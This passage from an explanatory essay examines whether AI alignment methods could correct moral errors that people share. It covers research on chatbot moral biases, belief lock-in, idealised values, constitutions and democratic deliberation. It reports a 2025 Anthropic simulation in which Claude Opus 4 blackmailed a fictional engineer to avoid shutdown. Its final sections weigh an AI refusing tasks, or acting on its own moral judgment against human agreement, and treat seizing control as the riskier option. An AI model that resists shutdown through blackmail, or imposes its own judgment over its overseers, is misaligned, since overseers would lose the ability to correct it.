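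In the second, they combined Delphi's judgments with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used a program to find the verdict that left the fewest contradictions. This version did 3.7 per cent better on questions designed to mislead Delphi, such as one about committing genocide to create jobs, and 2.0 per cent worse at matching the original crowdworkers. It is closer to reflective equilibrium, because a rule can overturn a judgment, although the program never revises the rules themselves. If the crowdworkers were wrong in some of those cases, a system that corrected them would also match them less often, so the lower match isn't necessarily a fault.

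### Moral dilemmas and the bias towards inaction

Delphi was a specialised system, but people now ask general chatbots for moral advice. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

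Cheung and colleagues found that the models gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Other dilemmas set the best overall consequences against a moral rule. In these, many people judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, and the models' answers showed this omission bias more strongly than people's did.

A second study, with 490 people, found the same thing and a new bias. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question meant that "no" recommended the opposite action. People didn't do this, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

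The two biases probably need different explanations. The models could have learned omission bias from people, and training of the kind Shapira and colleagues analyse could have strengthened it, though Cheung and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish the cause. The bias towards "no" can't simply be a copy of a human one, since people didn't show it. It is also a clearer example of moral error than omission bias. Some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but nobody thinks that the right action depends on whether the question's wording makes it a "yes" or a "no".

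Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They concluded that some earlier findings didn't hold up, which is a reason for caution about this kind of research.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by asking about every case twice. In one case, a friend could kill an injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Answering no to both means choosing inaction whatever the result.

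Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 such pairs:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

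In the three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased towards inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias and often chose to act in both versions. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced omission bias, whereas a delay and a prompt to reflect did not reduce order effects in philosophers' judgments.

The percentages overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues chose cases on which models playing the part of five moral theories disagreed. On average, the eight models answered "no to both" about 30 per cent of the time in these cases and 17 per cent in a random sample of all usable cases. Lee and colleagues also didn't test people on the same pairs, so their results can't show whether the models amplify a human bias. Several of the eight models were small or already old by 2026, and larger current ones may do better.

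### When people learn from their own opinions

Judgments also pass from machines to people, because people learn from chatbots. Suppose a valley woman half believes that hill villages can't store grain properly. She mentions this to a chatbot, and its developer trains the next version on her conversations and thousands of others. The new version tells her that hill villages store grain badly. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the developer then trains the following version on her more confident statements.

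Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could entrench a false belief in a whole population. Their mathematical model has one AI system and a number of people who never talk to each other, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making new measurements, which have random errors but are right on average. At every step, the AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result, and each person combines that with her own measurements.

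People discount what the AI tells them by some factor, and the AI discounts what each of them tells it. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone ends up with a false belief if

(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1.

If the product is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth. With 100 people, the product is 0.25 when trust is 0.05 in each direction, but 4 when trust is 0.2, which is too high for them to reach the truth. At that level, people count their own early errors again each time they hear them from the AI. Their confidence in those errors grows exponentially, so new measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate, never outweigh them.

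The people in this model start with independent errors. Without the AI, pooling their measurements once would give an excellent estimate, as in Condorcet's theorem. The loop creates the shared error, so even a community with no common prejudice could acquire one by relying on a chatbot trained on its members' opinions.

Millions of users may not be enough to meet the condition, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust an individual source less as the group behind it grows. They also do not settle how much fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire from sources other than people would counteract the loop.

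Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each held an opinion taken from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had only read and summarised their opinions. On all four topics the group moved towards one extreme. In the run they describe most fully, the average opinion started near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds opinions had gathered at about 0.9.

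No people took part in this simulation, and all the agents were copies of one model, so some of the convergence may come from that model's tendencies. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, which Qiu and colleagues list as something to change, because a belief is locked in only if people keep it despite evidence against it.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop among real users. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

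Qiu and colleagues found more support for a second prediction, that variety would start to fall faster when an updated model replaced an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage because something else may have changed around the time of the updates.

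The conversations show which subjects people typed about, but not whether they came to believe something false. A person can ask about fewer things without changing her mind about any of them. Even if opinions did become less varied, this could be a good sign or a bad one. Opinion can become less varied because people correct a mistake, as it did in Britain when nearly everyone came to reject slavery.

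## Proposals to give AI systems values that survive reflection

An AI system that learns from people's present opinions will probably learn their mistakes too. Several researchers have therefore proposed that it should learn what people would think after reflection, or what they conclude through a better process than rating answers one at a time. The proposals differ in whose judgments they use and in what can overturn those judgments. These two choices largely determine whether an error that everyone shares would be corrected.

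### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, asks what an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

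The AI would work out the volition of the whole human species by predicting what people would want after four changes:

- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster or better.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should not count his wish to kill.
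- They have "grown up farther together", so the prediction includes how people would influence each other.

The AI would then act only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky counts the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because predictions about distant future selves are unreliable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the task as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species".

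One stated purpose of the proposal is to correct shared errors. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to find practices that seem normal and harmless to us, as slavery once did to many people, but that we would later recognise as crimes.

Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining that the AI's programmers belong to al-Qaeda and are cautious enough to worry about ruining the future of Islam. Advising them to build in good values would be useless, because they would build in their own. They need advice that they would also want an atheist American programmer to follow. He thinks they would tell the American not to trust his present self, and to ask what he and everyone else would want after learning more. This is a good way to look for a remedy for shared error, since the remedy has to work for people who can't see that they need it.

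In the valley, the first change would correct much of the error. Valley people who knew how the hill villages store grain and settle disputes could no longer think the villagers incapable. But a man who knew all this and still thought hill people mattered less would change his mind only if he wished to be fairer, or if growing up further with other people made him fairer.

Yudkowsky expects most people to have such wishes but admits that he could be wrong. He calls it a real possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about niceness, and that the other 80 per cent would agree to exclude them or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He still refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the AI, because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

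The proposal also starts only from humans now alive. Those humans' extrapolated wishes would determine whether chimpanzees should count as citizens, so the hens on the farm would still depend on what people came to think of them.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. But he noted that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, many would have been horrified that federal law had imposed the view that black people were people, and most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge from 1800 might well have said no, and one appointed today might reject the correction of some error we still make. Without a judge, however, nobody could stop the AI if the prediction had gone wrong. Yudkowsky left open whether to appoint one.

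### Different idealisations, different values

All this assumes there is a fairly definite answer to what someone would want after reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*, where he criticises the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value.

A hypothetical novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this effect wonders whether her ideal self would have read the novel. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, and more facts about it don't seem to settle which it is.

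The example is mild compared with what "full information" would involve. Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something the present Carlsmith has no concepts for. The present Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien to the present Carlsmith's.

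Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right kind of idealisation. We could pick a procedure on its merits, without asking what the person thinks of it. Full information is the obvious candidate, but facts don't tell her how to settle conflicts between the things she values, and learning them in a different order might leave her with different values. Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle the matter either, since someone has to decide how much simplicity should count against intuition. (Freivogel's simulated agents agreed more or less often depending on exactly this kind of weighting.)

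We could instead use whatever procedure the person endorses now, but she may be torn between several or favour one that protects her present beliefs from any challenge.

Or we could use the procedure she would endorse after going through it. This test is far too easy to pass, or as Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because she would think it had shown her how much paperclips matter. The valley elder also passes. After twenty years of reflection, he thinks he reflected in the right way, partly because it led him to views he is sure are right.

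These objections damage Yudkowsky's proposal less than they first appear to. Carlsmith attacks the idea that one privileged idealisation defines what is valuable. He treats it as a separate, practical question whether some process would guide us better than our present selves do, and he thinks that different ideal selves might agree on quite a lot. For example, few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A developer could aim only at what nearly all of them agree on. But if people today share a prejudice, the developer would still need to know why their ideal selves agreed about it. They might all have discovered the error, or every idealisation might have started from the prejudice and left it in place.

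### Would a reflective society find the right view?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise similar doubts about whole societies in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions and with advanced AI to help them reflect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom doesn't show that people's values are close together, because these goods are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital, but with far more powerful technology they would want to build very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views could be close now even if more reflection would lead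 them very far apart.

The history of moral progress doesn't reassure MacAskill and Moorhouse either. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so naturally they see history moving in the right direction. Like Anderson, the two think that much of the improvement came from groups who spoke up for themselves, but future developers might design digital minds that never complain about being servants.

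MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people would avoid learning it, or would not want to act on it once they had. If there isn't, people have many choices to make as they reflect, such as what wellbeing consists of and how far to follow an argument away from their initial views. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points would all make the same choices.

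AI advisers would remove many factual and logical mistakes, but people might give them a narrow task. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. The valley council could likewise get excellent advice on how to govern the hills without asking whether it should govern them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, set a high standard for agreement. It must be close enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and on their view even two utilitarians could fall short if they disagreed about which experiences are best. A society could miss that standard by a long way and still abolish slavery or factory farming. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that reflection would find every moral error, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would find the worst ones.

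They put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. If most people wanted a familiar kind of utopia and a few wanted as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take our galaxy and the minority the others, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

Trade would help if a minority had already noticed an error and had something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider cases in which as few as one powerful person in a million has found the right view. But trade does not correct a mistake that everyone makes, and the victims of a mistake may have nothing to offer. The carriers in the caste village, for example, own no land and believe that they deserve their position.

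### Reflective equilibrium as a model for training

Philosophers have also used reflective equilibrium more directly. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers already follow something like it when they train language models and would do better to follow it deliberately. In the method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of a "constitution", a written set of principles for its behaviour. AI judgments based on the same principles then replace human ratings.

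Brophy matches the parts of the philosophical method to the parts of training:

| Reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The unfiltered text from which a model first learns |
| Considered judgments | Human ratings, chosen examples of good answers, early drafts of a constitution |
| Principles | The constitution's principles, the aims of a reward model, the regular patterns in the trained model's behaviour |
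| Background theories | Ethical theories, law and science, but also constitutions and reward models |

The constitution appears in three of the four rows, which is a problem if wide equilibrium is meant to correct shared errors. A developer who uses one document both as the principles and as a background theory breaks Daniels's independence constraint. Brophy recognises part of this problem. He notes that designers supply a model's constitution and that it isn't an independently supported theory, and he accepts that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting.

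Brophy finds that when he was writing, training with a constitution mostly ran in one direction, unlike reflective equilibrium. The principles corrected the model's answers, but surprising answers did not lead anyone to revise the principles. He compares this to how the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it.

He proposes measuring how often a model's answers, its principles and the relevant background theories contradict each other. If the contradictions persisted, people would review the constitution and perhaps change it. This process could revise principles as well as answers, and would probably catch many careless or conflicting principles.

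It would be less likely to catch the ten doctors' error. Their hospital's constitution might tell its AI assistant to relieve pain according to need. If the assistant had learned from the doctors that women need less relief, its answers would fit that principle and the score would show no contradiction. Brophy also suggests comparing a reward model's predictions with fresh human ratings, but new raters with the same prejudice would agree with the old ones. His method does allow outside evidence, such as the women's own pain scores, because he wants developers to draw on many disciplines and include people they might otherwise leave out.

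He also compares reflective equilibrium with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In a 2025 Anthropic simulation, the company's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Such tests reveal behaviour that breaks the developer's rules, but to find a mistake in the rules themselves, testers would have to consider that an answer that broke them might be right.

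### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, a much longer constitution for its Claude models. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Carlsmith, the critic of idealised values, wrote significant parts of it. They worked with many other people and also acknowledge contributions from several Claude models. The judgments in it therefore come mainly from a small group at one company and from models that the company had trained.

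*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to divide its confidence among different moral views, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to a definition of reflective equilibrium. It doesn't settle whether ethics is objective, a matter of human consensus, or something more complicated.

Claude has much less freedom to act on its conclusions than to reach them. Anthropic wants it to behave conventionally by default. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and exploitation, it should suspect the reasoning, however convincing each step looks. At the present stage of AI development, Claude should also put human oversight ahead of its wider ethical judgment. It may object or refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it may not deceive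 or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without realising it. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" have the final authority.

If Claude, on reflection, finds a mistake in Anthropic's constitution, it can get the mistake corrected only by persuading Anthropic. Anthropic expects parts of the constitution to look mistaken later, plans to revise it, and wants to know where Claude disagrees. This provides some of the two-way revision that Brophy found missing, though people decide whether anything changes.

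Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, and so doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. This is sensible, because training could produce that endorsement even if the constitution were wrong. Claude's disagreement might be more informative, because it would go against the training. But it could also result from a flaw in the training, so Anthropic would have to judge whether the constitution or the training was at fault.

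The instruction to distrust conclusions that conflict with widely shared values could help correct a shared error or help preserve it. The values are general enough for critics of an accepted practice to appeal to them, as abolitionists appealed to liberty. But someone listing such values in Britain in 1750 might have included respect for property. A model given that list might have concluded that every slave should be freed at once, then taken the conflict with respect for property as a sign that it had made a mistake.

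Even a perfect constitution would not guarantee perfect behaviour. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the constitution.

### Asking the public

A company could also let the public decide more of the values it gives an AI system. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one way of doing this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas.

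Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement that does best across the predicted rankings. The members criticise it, and the system revises it using their criticisms.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from minorities. A test with a representative sample of people in Britain gave similar results.

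If the ten doctors used the Habermas Machine, the tenth would at least see her objection reach the other nine. But the system looks for the statement that people will accept, and it doesn't check facts. A group that shared a prejudice would probably get a clear, fair-sounding statement of it. The participants' preferences and their growing agreement are good measures of mediation, but a false statement could score well on both.

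Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman try to find out which values people hold and which they consider wiser. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to if they wanted to respond well. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that participants judged wiser.

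About 89 per cent of participants felt the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had chosen these people as experts in advance.

This last result is encouraging because it suggests that people can correct shared errors by recognising a better view they wouldn't have thought of, at least sometimes. The valley woman who spent a winter in the hills might describe how she learned to ask what a village was trying to do before judging how well it did. Her neighbours might see that as wiser than assuming the village had failed, and an arrow would then lead from their view to hers.

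They might also think that the villagers had fooled her, in which case the arrow would point the other way. The graph records what people regard as growth, so any prejudice in how they recognise wisdom will affect it too. In the caste village, everyone might agree that a carrier becomes wiser by accepting the position he was born into. The graph also can't contain a value that no participant has put into words.

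### Learning from moral history

If present judgments contain errors, a model might learn from how past judgments changed. Tianyi Qiu, who later led the research on lock-in, and several colleagues built a set of tests for this in *ProgressGym* (2024). They used texts from nine centuries, the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to train 18 language models that represent the values of different periods. An AI system in these tests has to do one of three things:

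1. Keep up with human values as they change from century to century.
2. Predict how they will change next.
3. Cope with a feedback loop in which its own answers influence the people it is learning from.

The researchers supplied simple methods for others to improve on. One kind keeps updating a model as values change, and another tries to extend the trend in those changes.

Testing whether a system can predict later moral views from earlier ones addresses the problem more directly than any survey of present opinion, because a system that only copies the thirteenth century will do badly on later centuries. But the tests use the later century's views as the standard, so they reward a system for predicting change whether or not the change was an improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter over 70 billion land animals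 a year. A system that correctly predicted this change in 1900 would have scored well by learning to accept factory farming.

The evidence also comes from people who could write and whose words survived. A model trained in the eighteenth century would have learned from far more writing by planters and merchants than by the people they enslaved. A system also has only one history to learn from, so if British abolition depended partly on luck, as Brown's work suggests, the system could infer a trend that did not exist.

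Researchers could train an AI system only on texts from before 1750, give it a method of reflection, and see whether it came to reject slavery. Most people now agree that slavery is wrong, so the experiment would show whether reflection corrected the system's values or merely changed them. The researchers would have to keep later ideas out of the design, and success on slavery would not show that the same method could find an error we still make.

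### Keeping to present agreement or departing from it

Every proposal has to specify how far an AI system may depart from what people now agree on. The case for keeping it close to that agreement is strongest when nobody can reliably inspect its values. The system may have learned the wrong values in training, or a clever user may have persuaded it with a bad argument. If thousands of copies then acted on the mistake, people might not be able to undo the result. If the system accepts correction, they still have a chance to do so.

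But such a system would have helped slave traders in 1750, perhaps while expressing doubts. It would have made the trade more efficient and given merchants better arguments for it. People can correct the system only if they see the error themselves, and the system might make that less likely.

In a slaveholding society, an AI system free to act on its own reflection could have sided with the slaves. It could just as easily have reached a monstrous conclusion and acted on that. In either case it would have told people that nearly everyone was wrong, and it would have had arguments. Neither its confidence nor its approval of its own reasoning would have helped them tell the two cases apart.

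One compromise is to let the system refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong without letting it impose its own view. Yudkowsky's rule that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about is similar, and so is Anthropic's permission for Claude to object and refuse. Such a system could decline to plan a slave voyage, but it could not seize the ship. This seems much safer than letting it act freely on its own judgment, though refusal also gives it power once people depend on it. If every merchant needed it to plan a voyage, its refusal could end the slave trade, but a mistaken refusal could just as easily stop ships from carrying food or medicine.

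People could also check some of the system's claims without trusting its values. The doctors could compare what it said about pain with their patients' own scores, and the valley council could test a claim about the hills by letting one village run its own court for five years. But if the valley people accepted all the facts and still thought hill people mattered less, the system would have no test result to show them. It could only argue, and they would judge its arguments with the same prejudice it was trying to correct.
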